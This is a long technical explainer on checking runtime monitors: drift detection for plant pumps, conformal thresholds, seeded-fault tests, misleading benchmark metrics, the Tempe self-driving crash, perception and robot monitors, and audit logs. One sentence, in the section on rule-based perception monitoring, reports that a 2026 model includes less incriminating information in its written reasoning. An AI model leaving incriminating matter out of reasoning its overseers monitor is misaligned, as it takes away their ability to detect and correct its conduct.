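Finally, the fault may leave no trace in the sensor readings. A crack in the pump casing might not change vibration, temperature, current or flow until the casing leaks, and retraining the monitor would not help. But a monitor can also miss a fault that does affect the readings. If the plant has several confirmed examples of the fault, a developer can check by training a classifier to separate them from healthy data. If the classifier also fails, the plant probably needs another sensor or a scheduled inspection.

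### Telling drift from a fault

A common way to detect drift is the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta\right), \qquad \text{drift if } m_t - \min_{s \le t} m_s > h$$

Here $x_i$ is the monitored quantity, $\bar{x}_i$ is its average so far, $\delta$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and $h$ is the limit. Suppose pump 37's vibration error has long averaged 0 and now averages 1. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $h = 10$, the sum grows by about 0.5 an hour and reaches the limit in about 20 hours. The test detects that something has changed, but it can't distinguish a worn bearing from a change in how the plant runs the pump.

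In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish failures from domain shifts, which are healthy changes in the data, such as the start of a new product. Their data came from a simulator of a cold rolling mill, in which four pairs of rolls in turn press steel strip thinner. The 10,000 samples covered one main product, three rare ones, and a bearing failure at the second pair of rolls. They trained four standard detectors, including an isolation forest and an autoencoder, on the main product. All four tended to flag healthy samples of the rare products as well as the failure.

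Their own method measures how far recent motor currents and torques differ from earlier ones and applies a modified Page–Hinkley test to the result. After each detected change, it adapts a classifier to the new conditions in batches of 50 samples. It then computes each sensor's SHAP values and plots them batch by batch for an expert.

The test detected all four changes 10 to 50 samples late, and took longest to detect the failure. In the plots, the typical contributions of current and torque at the second pair of rolls fell clearly during the failure, but not during the healthy products. An expert from the steel factory, who had already named current and torque as the most important signs of bearing wear, confirmed the results.

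The explanations also provide a check on what the adapted model has learned. If a vibration of 3 mm/s used to count towards a fault and now counts towards normal operation, the model may have adapted to a failure as if it were a healthy change. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn of this danger, but in their workflow the model adapts while the operator is still deciding. A plant would be safer keeping the old model in service until someone has established the cause.

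The evidence is limited, and Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues call their results preliminary. They simulated only one failure and didn't test whether experts could identify it from the plots without being told the answer. When they applied the Page–Hinkley test to the SHAP values to automate the decision, it also flagged torque at two healthy pairs of rolls. The classifier also needs labelled samples after each change. In the failure period, 77% of samples were anomalous, compared with 6% to 13% for the products, so a plant with such labels could notice the failure from the anomaly rate and would have little need for the plots. They also list gradual shifts as a weakness of their method, and bearing wear is often gradual.

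For the pumps, evidence from outside the model is usually easier to get. A change that affects all 100 pumps on the day the river warms is probably drift, while one that affects only pump 37 is more likely to be a fault or a bad sensor. The maintenance log shows whether anyone worked on the pump, and a hand-held reading shows whether it really vibrates more.

### What a conformal threshold controls

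Drift also undermines thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee, such as conformal thresholds. To set a conformal threshold, an engineer ranks the scores from a healthy period and chooses a value that only a small share exceed. Thirty days of pump data give 72,000 scores, so for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the threshold is the 72nd highest. If a new healthy score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 72,001, its chance of exceeding the threshold is just under 0.1%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

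The guarantee holds only if the old and new healthy scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Winter scores don't meet this condition if the plant uses the threshold in a hot summer. The false-alarm rate is also an average over all the pumps, so one noisy pump could produce most of the 2.4 false alarms a day.

Koistinen and colleagues used a conformal threshold with their graph network on SWaT, the water-treatment test plant. They applied it to the rise in the score from one ten-second window to the next, rather than to the score itself. This prevents repeated alarms during a long attack, but it suits sudden attacks better than gradual wear. In the hour when pump 37's worn bearing first pushes its score above 2, the score rises by only about 0.13, and a healthy pump's score can easily change by more than that.

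The target false-alarm rate was 0.1%, or about one false alarm every three hours. Six days of normal data were too few for a stricter target. For some plants, even one false alarm in six months may be too many, so they would need a rate roughly a thousand times lower.

The threshold worked on data from 2015, the same year as the training data. On normal data from 2017, the false-alarm rate rose to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour, and many of the alarms came from the same few sensors. Koistinen and colleagues recalibrated the threshold with the 2017 data without changing the model. On recordings from 2019, the false-alarm rate stayed at its target, but the model no longer detected attacks effectively. A model retrained on the 2017 data had the same problem. The researchers suspect that the test plant's configuration had changed, so that the old relationships between components no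 longer held. The 2019 recordings contain only 11 attacks, too few to measure the drop in detection precisely.

A controlled false-alarm rate therefore does not show how many faults the monitor misses. If an engineer replaced the model with a random number generator and set a conformal threshold on its output, false alarms would stay at 0.1% and the monitor would detect faults only by luck. The rate is still worth tracking because a rise can reveal drift without any labelled faults. But recalibrating removes that sign, so engineers then need another way to check whether the monitor still works.

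### Testing with seeded faults

The most direct check is to repeat the seeded-fault tests while the monitor is in service. The tests should use faults that the plant relies on the monitor to catch, at the smallest size that still leaves time to act. They should cover different loads and seasons, because the mounting and sensor problems above might show up only under some of these conditions.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
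|---|---|---|
| Replay a recorded fault | Feed readings from an earlier bearing failure to a copy of the monitor | The pump or its sensors may have changed since |
| Add a fault to live readings | Software adds 0.04 mm/s an hour to a copy of a healthy pump's vibration | The engineer may leave out side effects, such as a warmer bearing |
| Create a physical fault | A technician fits a small unbalanced weight to a pump on a test rig | Many faults are too costly or dangerous to create |

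Testers must never alter readings that a controller or safety trip uses. They should inject faults into a copy of the data, limit the size of the faults, and have the software remove them after a set time. The real readings should keep going to a second copy of the monitor, and the shift supervisor should know about the test even if the operators don't. Otherwise a real fault on pump 37 during a test could go unnoticed, or an operator could dismiss it as part of the exercise.

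Seeded faults test a monitor only on the faults that somebody thought to try. If the engineers at Salem had not had records of diffuser faults, they might never have tried one, and their autoencoder would have passed. An artificial fault can also be easier to detect than a real one, for example if it begins with an unnatural jump.

To look for faults that nobody thought to test for, technicians could thoroughly inspect two pumps each week, chosen at random from those that have raised no alarm. If 104 inspections in a year find nothing, the plant can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of pumps without alarms have a fault that the inspection would find. That still allows for up to three such pumps at any time.

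### How many tests, and how often

Suppose the monitor detects 60 seeded bearing faults out of 60. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

A perfect result therefore still allows for a miss rate of up to about 5%. With no misses, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. With one miss in 60, it rises to about 8%. The bound applies only to faults of the kind tested, so it doesn't cover diffuser faults. The 60 faults must also be independent, as in the acceptance tests.

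Testing must also be frequent enough. The formula for watchdogs, $\lambda T/2$, applies here too, where $\lambda$ is now the monitor's own rate of silent failures per year. The table assumes that the monitor silently loses its ability to detect bearing faults once in five years, that the next test reveals the loss, and that the plant repairs it at once. The last column also assumes 20 faults a year.

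| Test interval | Share of time the monitor is blind | Faults that occur while it is blind |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10% | 2 a year |
| Every three months | 2.5% | 1 every two years |
| Monthly | 0.8% | 1 every six years |

Repairs are rarely immediate. Two weeks of repair every five years would add 0.8% of blind time, doubling the total for monthly tests. The plant would then gain more from faster repairs than from weekly testing.

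A monitor may also lose only part of its ability to detect faults. If it still detects half of all bearing faults, a test with one seeded fault has a 50% chance of revealing the problem, and five such tests have a 97% chance. Five independent tests a month add up to 60 a year, which is enough for the 5% bound if none fails. The count has to restart after each retraining because the earlier results came from a different model.

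### Why benchmark scores overstate detection

Suppliers may offer published benchmark scores instead of such tests. Point adjustment, a scoring rule from 2018, inflates many of these scores. If the detector flags any moment of a labelled anomaly, the rule counts every moment of that anomaly as detected. The rationale is that one timely alert may be enough for an operator to react.

The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags). *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows that random scores can match leading detectors under point adjustment.

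Suppose 10% of the data is anomalous, in stretches of 500 points, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. It will flag at least one point in a given stretch with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%.

| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point separately | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 92% | 99% | 0.95 |
| Composite: precision by point, recall by anomaly | 10% | 99% | 0.18 |

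When one warning per anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite score instead. It keeps point adjustment's reasonable assumption that the operator needs only one alarm, but still penalises the random detector for its false alarms.

Scoring each point separately gives long attacks more weight than short ones. Koistinen and colleagues report that one long, easily detected attack accounts for about 60% of the anomalous points in the 2015 SWaT data, though elsewhere in the same paper they say only that it exceeds 40%. At 60%, a detector that found only this attack, with no false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.75. Their autoencoders scored 0.71 to 0.72 while detecting five or six of the 41 attacks. Choosing the graph network's setting by F1 would have meant missing more attacks. Its F1 was 0.77 when it detected 15 attacks. With the conformal threshold it detected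 20, but its F1 was 0.03, partly because that threshold doesn't keep flagging an attack in progress.

Researchers have proposed many replacements, but none is generally accepted. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, listed nine properties that a measure should have, such as giving higher scores for earlier alarms and fewer redundant ones. None of the 37 existing measures they examined had all nine. They then proposed their own measure, which does, so tests by other researchers would help.

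*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacements with detectors that had no skill, including random noise. The table shows how often such a detector came within 10% of the best real one on 250 series with one anomaly each.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, based on detection and false-alarm rates | 4% | 25% | 60% |
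| VUS-PR, based on precision and recall | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Point adjustment only if half the anomaly is flagged | 2% | 8% | 14% |

The replacement metrics are therefore reliable if researchers report a single run, but some are very misleading if researchers try many runs and publish the best. VUS-PR is less affected because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of the data that is anomalous, however often someone runs it. The pattern was similar on three of four other benchmarks, though on one of them even VUS-PR reached 25%. Lyu didn't test SWaT or WADI, the water-distribution test plant, so the figures may differ for industrial data.

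Papers from 2026 disagree about how to score fault detectors. *PaAno* drops point adjustment and uses a benchmark with corrected labels. *Detecting the Undetectable* still reports point-adjusted scores beside stricter ones, because an industrial fault often lasts for many readings. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, a review from October, favours affiliation and VUS measures for long anomalies. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* rejects affiliation F1 because it overrates random predictions. Lyu's results support rejecting it, at least where researchers can choose their best run.

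A better score can't fix poor data. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* lists wrong labels, trivial anomalies and unrealistically frequent anomalies among the flaws of common datasets, including SWaT. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly all anomalies in SWaT and WADI show up in single sensors. A high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a monitor would notice a bearing temperature that is normal at full load but worrying at half load. Vautier and colleagues also point out that benchmarks score every past time point, while EDF needs one decision about the latest day.

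Buyers should ask suppliers how many separate faults the monitor detected, how long it took to detect each one, how many false alarms it raised per day, and how many runs the reported result is based on. They should also ask how a random detector with the same number of alarms would score. Even with these figures, buyers need to test the monitor on the plant's own pumps.

### Rules for retraining, rollback and reverting

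Staff should diagnose the problem before retraining a monitor. If false alarms have increased, the cause could be a process change, a sensor problem or a fault, and only a process change clearly calls for a new model. Before a pump's recent data go into the training set, a technician should confirm with a hand-held reading or an inspection that the pump is healthy.

The new model then has to pass the same seeded-fault tests as the old one, at the same false-alarm rate. Shi and colleagues note that fit to healthy data doesn't measure detection, so a closer fit is not enough. The developer should reject a model that misses a type of fault its predecessor caught, even if it detects more faults overall. The developer should also run the two models side by side for a few weeks, with only the old one sending alarms.

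These checks can still miss slow wear, because each model differs only slightly from the last. The plant should keep the first accepted model as a reference and compare every later model with it. If a new model predicts vibration more than 0.4 mm/s higher than the reference does for the same pump and load, an engineer must explain why before the new model is used. In the retraining example above, this rule would have stopped the process within the first year. After a confirmed change, such as new mountings, the engineer can approve a new reference model.

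Rollback means returning to the previous model. The developer should store each model together with its threshold, scaling and list of sensors, because an old model hasn't been tested with a new threshold. Rollback works when the new model is at fault, but not when the plant has changed, because the old model is then out of date too.

When a monitor no longer detects faults, the plant needs a simpler one to fall back on. With five seeded faults a month, a workable rule is to run five more after one miss and to switch to the simpler monitor after two misses. A monitor that still detects 95% of these faults would miss two or more of the first five only about 2% of the time, while one that detects half would do so 81% of the time.

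The fallback must also raise an alarm early enough for the plant to act. With wear that adds 0.04 mm/s an hour, a single vibration limit of 4.5 mm/s would trigger an alarm after about 63 hours, nine hours before the bearing seizes. The plant needs 44 hours to decide on a replacement and fit it. The separate limit of 3.0 mm/s for half load would trigger after 25 hours, which leaves enough time. Engineers should therefore keep limits for each load range up to date and include them in the monthly tests. After a switch to these limits, the learned monitor should return to service only once it has again passed the full set of seeded-fault tests.

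## Monitoring vehicles and robots when there is little time to act

The plant has 28 hours to detect a worn pump bearing. A car at 44 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so a monitor that checks its perception model (the network that finds and labels objects in the sensor data) may have only two or three seconds to detect an error. The car also acts on its own decisions, so if the model misses a pedestrian, the car drives on as if the road were clear.

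As with the pumps, detection must leave enough time to decide and act. For a moving machine, a human decision can take up most of that time.

### Who or what receives the alarm

The alarm can go to an automatic fallback, a safety driver in the vehicle or a remote operator. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) describe several fallbacks: a car can make a controlled emergency stop, hand over to a backup controller, or slow down and leave more distance to the car in front. They think a simple backup with no learned model is more robust than a second AI model.

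A safety driver has to look up, recognise the hazard and take control. A remote operator has to do the same over a network. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the command takes half a second to return, a car at 44 mph travels 20 metres during those delays alone. Neither person has time to read which sensor contributed most to an alarm. Engineers read that explanation afterwards, so the software has to save it in the event log when the alarm occurs.

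Developers have nevertheless relied heavily on people. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports how developers handled errors and violations by autonomous components. The most common answer was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control to the operator (20%), while autonomous action accounted for 16%. Only 34 people answered this question. They could choose several answers, and the percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all answers rather than of people. The data also date from 2019, when only 12% of the components in the survey used machine learning, so current practice may differ.

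### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software labels her a vehicle | None |
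| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" | None |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", outside the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | None |
| 1.2 | Label changes to "bicycle", in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | None |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; software plans a gradual slowdown | Audible alert |

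The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. Until the alert, the tablet beside her had shown the route and the car's movement. The software had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

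Uber added the one-second suppression to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The persistence rule for the pumps has a similar purpose, but it uses a few of the 28 hours available. In Tempe, the suppression used 1 of the 1.2 seconds left before the collision. When it ended, the software was allowed to apply its maximum permitted braking only if that would prevent the collision. That much braking could not prevent it, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

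A rough calculation suggests that late recognition mattered more than the suppression. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact to avoid it. The software recognised the emergency a second after that. Braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

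#### The operator as a safeguard

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about overreliance on the automation. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators the previous autumn and rarely checked the video from the camera facing them.

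An alert at the start of the suppression would probably have come too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken three seconds to take control after a different alert. If she had responded at the same speed and braked very hard, the operator would have needed an alert about 4.2 seconds before the impact. At that point, the software still labelled the woman a stationary vehicle outside the car's path.

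#### The disabled braking system

The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was active. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

In simulations by Volvo, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a constant walking speed, which probably favours the system. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

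After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system active, removed the suppression and made its software retain an object's past positions when the object's label changed. In Uber's simulation, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Judging perception without knowing the right answer

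A perception model produces a label and a confidence score even when the label is wrong. A runtime monitor has no correct answer to compare the label with, so it needs indirect evidence. It can check whether the model often fails in the current conditions, whether the labels stay consistent over time, or whether they conflict with data from another sensor.

The Tempe records show inconsistent labels. A rule that raised an alarm after three label changes within two seconds would have triggered about 3.8 seconds before the impact, while the car could still stop. This rule is easy to write in hindsight, and it might produce many false alarms. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so its engineers could have tested such rules on past recordings.

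### A monitor that reads the conditions

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that uses driving conditions to predict whether an object detector will miss something. They tested it on images recorded on real roads. Each image had labels for weather, scene and time of day, and software added measurements such as brightness, contrast and blur.

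To learn the rules, they ran the detector on 6,127 images and recorded when it missed an object. An algorithm then grouped images with similar conditions and calculated a typical example, or prototype, for each group. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect the detector to be reliable", or unreliable. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group partially:

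$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $o$ is the image's conditions, $p$ is the prototype and $\sigma$ is the group's spread. The membership $\mu$ is 1 for an image identical to the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.1 at $3\sigma$.

The algorithm found ten groups of images and linked two of them to missed objects. One contained dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other showed city streets on overcast days. An engineer can look at a representative image from each group and exclude those conditions from the car's permitted use. Excluding the overcast group is harder, because other images of city streets in daylight were in the reliable groups. The overcast group's prototype includes a brightness of 111.2 and a contrast of 3.284, which would mean little to a driver.

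Salvi and colleagues then tested the monitor on about 2,300 other images that met the permitted conditions. They used three measures:

- Safety gain is the share of images in which the detector made an error and the monitor raised an alarm.
- Residual hazard is the share in which the detector made an error and the monitor raised no alarm.
- Availability cost is the share in which the detector was right but the monitor raised an alarm, so the car would have given up automated driving unnecessarily.

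They measured these for all missed objects and again for hazardous misses only, where failing to detect a stopped car ahead could lead to a collision.

| Errors counted | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| All misses | Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| All misses | Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
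| Hazardous misses | Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Hazardous misses | Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Hazardous misses | Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupted the car but hardly made it safer. It raised an alarm on about 3% of all images and caught about 4% of the images with a missed object. It caught none of the hazardous misses, which occurred in roughly 11 images. The neural network caught most of these, but only by raising an alarm on more than three-quarters of all images.

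Salvi and colleagues claim that their monitor increases safety more than others do, but these figures don't support that. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions. That is plausible for hazardous misses, which were rare, but the detector still missed something in about 41% of the remaining images. The figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which should be the same for every monitor on the same images. When all misses are counted, the sum ranges from 40% to 47%, so small differences between monitors are not reliable evidence that one is better.

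The rules seem more useful before driving than during it, because they give engineers a short list of conditions to investigate but cannot reliably predict which image will contain a dangerous miss.

### A monitor that checks outputs against written rules

Yang and Wang take a different approach with FAME, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment. Engineers write a rule for the perception model's outputs, and software turns it into a small program that checks every new camera frame. The rules use signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold within set times. For example:

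$$G\bigl((\text{distance} < 30 \land \text{pedestrian}) \rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{confidence} > 0.8)\bigr)$$

$G$ means "always", and $F_{[0,0.1]}$ means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The formula requires that whenever the model detects a pedestrian within 30 metres, its confidence exceeds 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

FAME was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. The test rule required the model's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the model broke this rule in 31 without any sign of trouble. FAME caught 29 of those failures, or 94%. In one, low sun blinded the camera, and the model lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. FAME raised an alarm because the tracked pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

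With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also say they counted a failure whenever the output broke the written rule, which is what FAME checks, so a high detection rate is partly due to how they defined failure.

#### Why the rule missed two failures

In both missed cases, the model labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only confidence and consistency, so the wrong label did not violate it. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, because the monitor correctly checked the rule it had. The distinction helps an engineer fix the problem, but the car would still have had no warning.

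Under a proposed new rule, the model must never label a real pedestrian a statue. This can be checked in simulation, where each object's true label is available, but not on the road. A usable rule would need evidence that the car can observe, such as movement by an object labeled a statue.

Uber's software never labelled the woman in Tempe a pedestrian, so the original rule might have failed there for the same reason. The rule's 30-metre range would also have been too short, because at 44 mph Uber's car would have covered that distance in about 1.5 seconds and needed 41 metres to stop. Engineers should derive the distance in such a rule from the highest permitted speed.

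#### False alarms and explanations

FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario. If each scenario represented a minute of driving, that would mean up to about two false alarms an hour. They give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult scenarios that the model handled correctly, where false alarms are more likely. They also don't report testing a fallback, so the results don't show whether the alarms came early enough to prevent a collision.

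Each alarm comes with the rule in plain English, the margin by which the output broke it, the signals responsible and a suggested repair. Yang and Wang designed this record for other software first and people second. The record gives an engineer a precise place to start investigating, although it doesn't explain why the network lost the pedestrian.

Monitors that read a software agent's written reasoning depend on that reasoning staying informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

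### Whether the alarm comes early enough to help

A monitor can detect a failure correctly but too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this for simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their software saved the complete state of the simulation every eight or ten steps during each task. For a sample of runs, it later returned to each saved point and tried different responses several times. The robot either continued as before or followed a recovery script, in which it paused, put down anything it was holding and backed away.

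The "recoverability horizon" is the latest saved point from which a response still has at least a 50% chance of success. An alarm after that point is too late for that response. In one set of tests, the robot failed 66 times. If it continued what it was doing, only 14 of those failures had any point that met the 50% standard. With the recovery script as a second option, 34 did. For a deliberately weakened version of the same robot, however, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

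For the 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm had not moved for some time detected 88% of the 66 failures, but on average only at step 133. Every monitor raised its alarm after the horizon for continuing in more than half of the cases where the researchers could compare the two. Random alarms were also late about 73% of the time in some tests, so the short window partly explains the late alarms.

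#### The cost of stopping a robot that would have succeeded

The researchers set each monitor's threshold to produce false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new tasks, a monitor that reads the robot model's internal state produced false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs. It was good at ranking failed runs above successful ones, but its threshold did not keep the false-alarm rate at 5% on those tasks.

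To find out how many false alarms are acceptable, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the cost of stopping and restarting the robot with the cost of never intervening. Their break-even rate can be written as

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d\,s}{k}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures detected, $s$ is the saving from stopping a failed run early, and $k$ is the cost of a false alarm. They measured costs in resets and valued the time of a typical successful run at 0.1 resets.

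For the monitor that detects a lack of movement, $p$ was 0.137 and $d$ was 0.88. A correct alarm saved about 0.09 resets and a false one added about 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the benefit of about 14 correct ones. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 1%, but the monitor's rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% in the two main sets of tests.

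Common measures of detection and timing did not reveal this problem. They favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 matching cost comparisons showed that a monitor cost less than never intervening. One reason the measures did not reveal it is that every failed run lasted until the 220-step time limit, so a program that only counted steps could separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly.

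The cost results depend heavily on which losses from a failure are counted. The model includes time and resets but not damage or injuries. If each correct alarm also came early enough to prevent damage worth one reset, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 12%, and the monitor with 7.25% false alarms would be worth using. Failures were more common in some tests with weakened robots, where the monitor that reads internal states sometimes reduced costs. Physical robots may give different results because their contacts, delays and recovery costs differ from those in the simulator.

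### What to require when no person can respond in time

The buyer should first measure how long people take to respond to an unexpected alert, including those who are looking elsewhere. If that time plus the machine's stopping time is longer than the monitor's warning time, the specification must assign the response to an automatic fallback. A safety driver can still help, but the safety case shouldn't depend on the driver.

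| Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| The fallback starts before a deadline based on speed and stopping distance | Move a dummy across the vehicle's path at the highest permitted speed, and record when braking starts |
| The vehicle brakes even if it can only reduce the impact | Release the dummy too late for the vehicle to stop, and measure the impact speed |
| The alert sounds as soon as the software recognises an emergency | Compare the two times in the event log |
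| The fallback works without the main perception model | Switch off that model's output on a closed course, and check that the vehicle still avoids an obstacle |
| The vehicle slows or stops safely if the monitor fails | Stop the monitor's program during a closed-course run |
| The rules cover wrong and unstable labels | Use seeded faults that change "pedestrian" to "statue" or switch the label every half second |
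| False alarms stay below a limit based on the cost of the fallback | Count them on new routes or tasks, at normal speed |

The limit on false alarms should depend on the response. Hard braking on a clear motorway can cause a crash, while slowing gently delays the trip by a few seconds. A vehicle can therefore act on weak evidence if its first response is mild. Under Uber's original braking limits, slowing from 44 to 30 mph at the first sign of unstable labels would have cut the stopping distance from 41 metres to about 22. The vehicle could then return to its normal speed if the labels became stable, or brake hard if they did not.

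If the fallback can't meet its deadline, the buyer should lower the permitted speed until it can. For a robot arm, that might mean moving slowly whenever a person is within reach. If even the lowest useful speed leaves too little time, the machine should not operate near people.

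## Keeping records and auditing the monitor

If pump 37 seizes without warning, an investigator will need records that the plant kept at the time to find out why the monitor raised no alarm. An auditor can use the same records to find weaknesses that could make the monitor miss a failure, before a pump fails.

### Why an alarm log is not enough

Suppose a plant logs only alarms, and the log has no entry for pump 37. The missing entry could have several causes, and an auditor would need a fuller log to tell them apart.

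| Log for the hours before the pump seized | Cause of the silence |
|---|---|
| Scores of 1.9, fresh readings | The fault stayed just below the threshold |
| Scores of 0.4, identical vibration readings for hours | The vibration sensor was stuck |
| No scores | The monitor had stopped, or had left out this pump |
| Scores of 2.6, alarms suppressed since a repair last month | Somebody forgot to end the suppression |
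| Scores of 2.6, alarm sent, no confirmation from the display | The alarm path had failed |

Each cause needs a different repair. A log that records only alarms also makes the monitor look better than it is, because it includes false alarms but not missed faults.

### CISA's audit-trail example

The CISA guidance of December 2025 gives a short example of a predictive-maintenance system. The system can read plant data but not change anything, and it recommends when to take equipment out of service. Engineers follow its performance on dashboards, and a statistical check looks for outliers in the downtime it predicts. An audit trail records all of the system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs.

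Suppose the system usually predicts about 6 hours of downtime for a pump repair, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. A check set at three standard deviations flags anything outside 3 to 9 hours. The system then predicts 60 hours for pump 37. An engineer looks up the inputs recorded at that time and finds a bearing temperature of 0 °C, caused by a loose cable. The output alone would not have shown whether the cause was a bad reading or a serious fault.

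CISA also asks that the AI have its own identity in the logs, separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. If the monitor closed alarms under the shift supervisor's account, an investigator would think a person had made the decision.

Plant staff can reconstruct a calculation from timestamps, inputs and outputs if they also know which model ran. These records don't show what happened to an alarm afterwards. The table gives a fuller record for the alarm on pump 37.

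| Item | Entry | Named in CISA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All four sensors' readings, as the monitor received them, with the time of each reading | Yes |
| Result | Expected values, errors of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and a score of 2.625 | Yes |
| Versions | Model 7 and its scaling; threshold 2; alarm if three of the last five scores are high | No |
| Explanation | The exact text on the display, with the method and settings behind it | Only if it counts as an output |
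| Delivery | Sent at 14:00:05; display confirmed at 14:00:07 | No |
| Response | Operator acknowledged at 14:09; technician measured 3.3 mm/s at 19:40 | No |
| Changes | Every suppression, override, threshold change and retraining, with the person, time, reason and end date | No |

The recorded inputs must be those the monitor actually received, because the data in a historian can change later. If a network fault delays some readings, the historian may fill the gap the next day, and a replay would then use data the monitor never had. All the systems should also share one clock. If the alarm server's clock runs ten minutes fast, the operator will appear to have acknowledged the alarm before it arrived.

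A derailment in New South Wales shows why logs should record whether alerts reach the staff who need them. Rail Express' *Better risk management from NSW derailment* reports that the track operator sent weather alerts by email, which did not ensure that staff noticed them or acted in time. The weather company's alerts also did not reliably match its service agreement.

### How much storage the log needs

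The pumps' 400 sensors each produce one 8-byte reading a second:

$$100 \times 4 \times 8 \times 86{,}400 \approx 276 \text{ million bytes a day}$$

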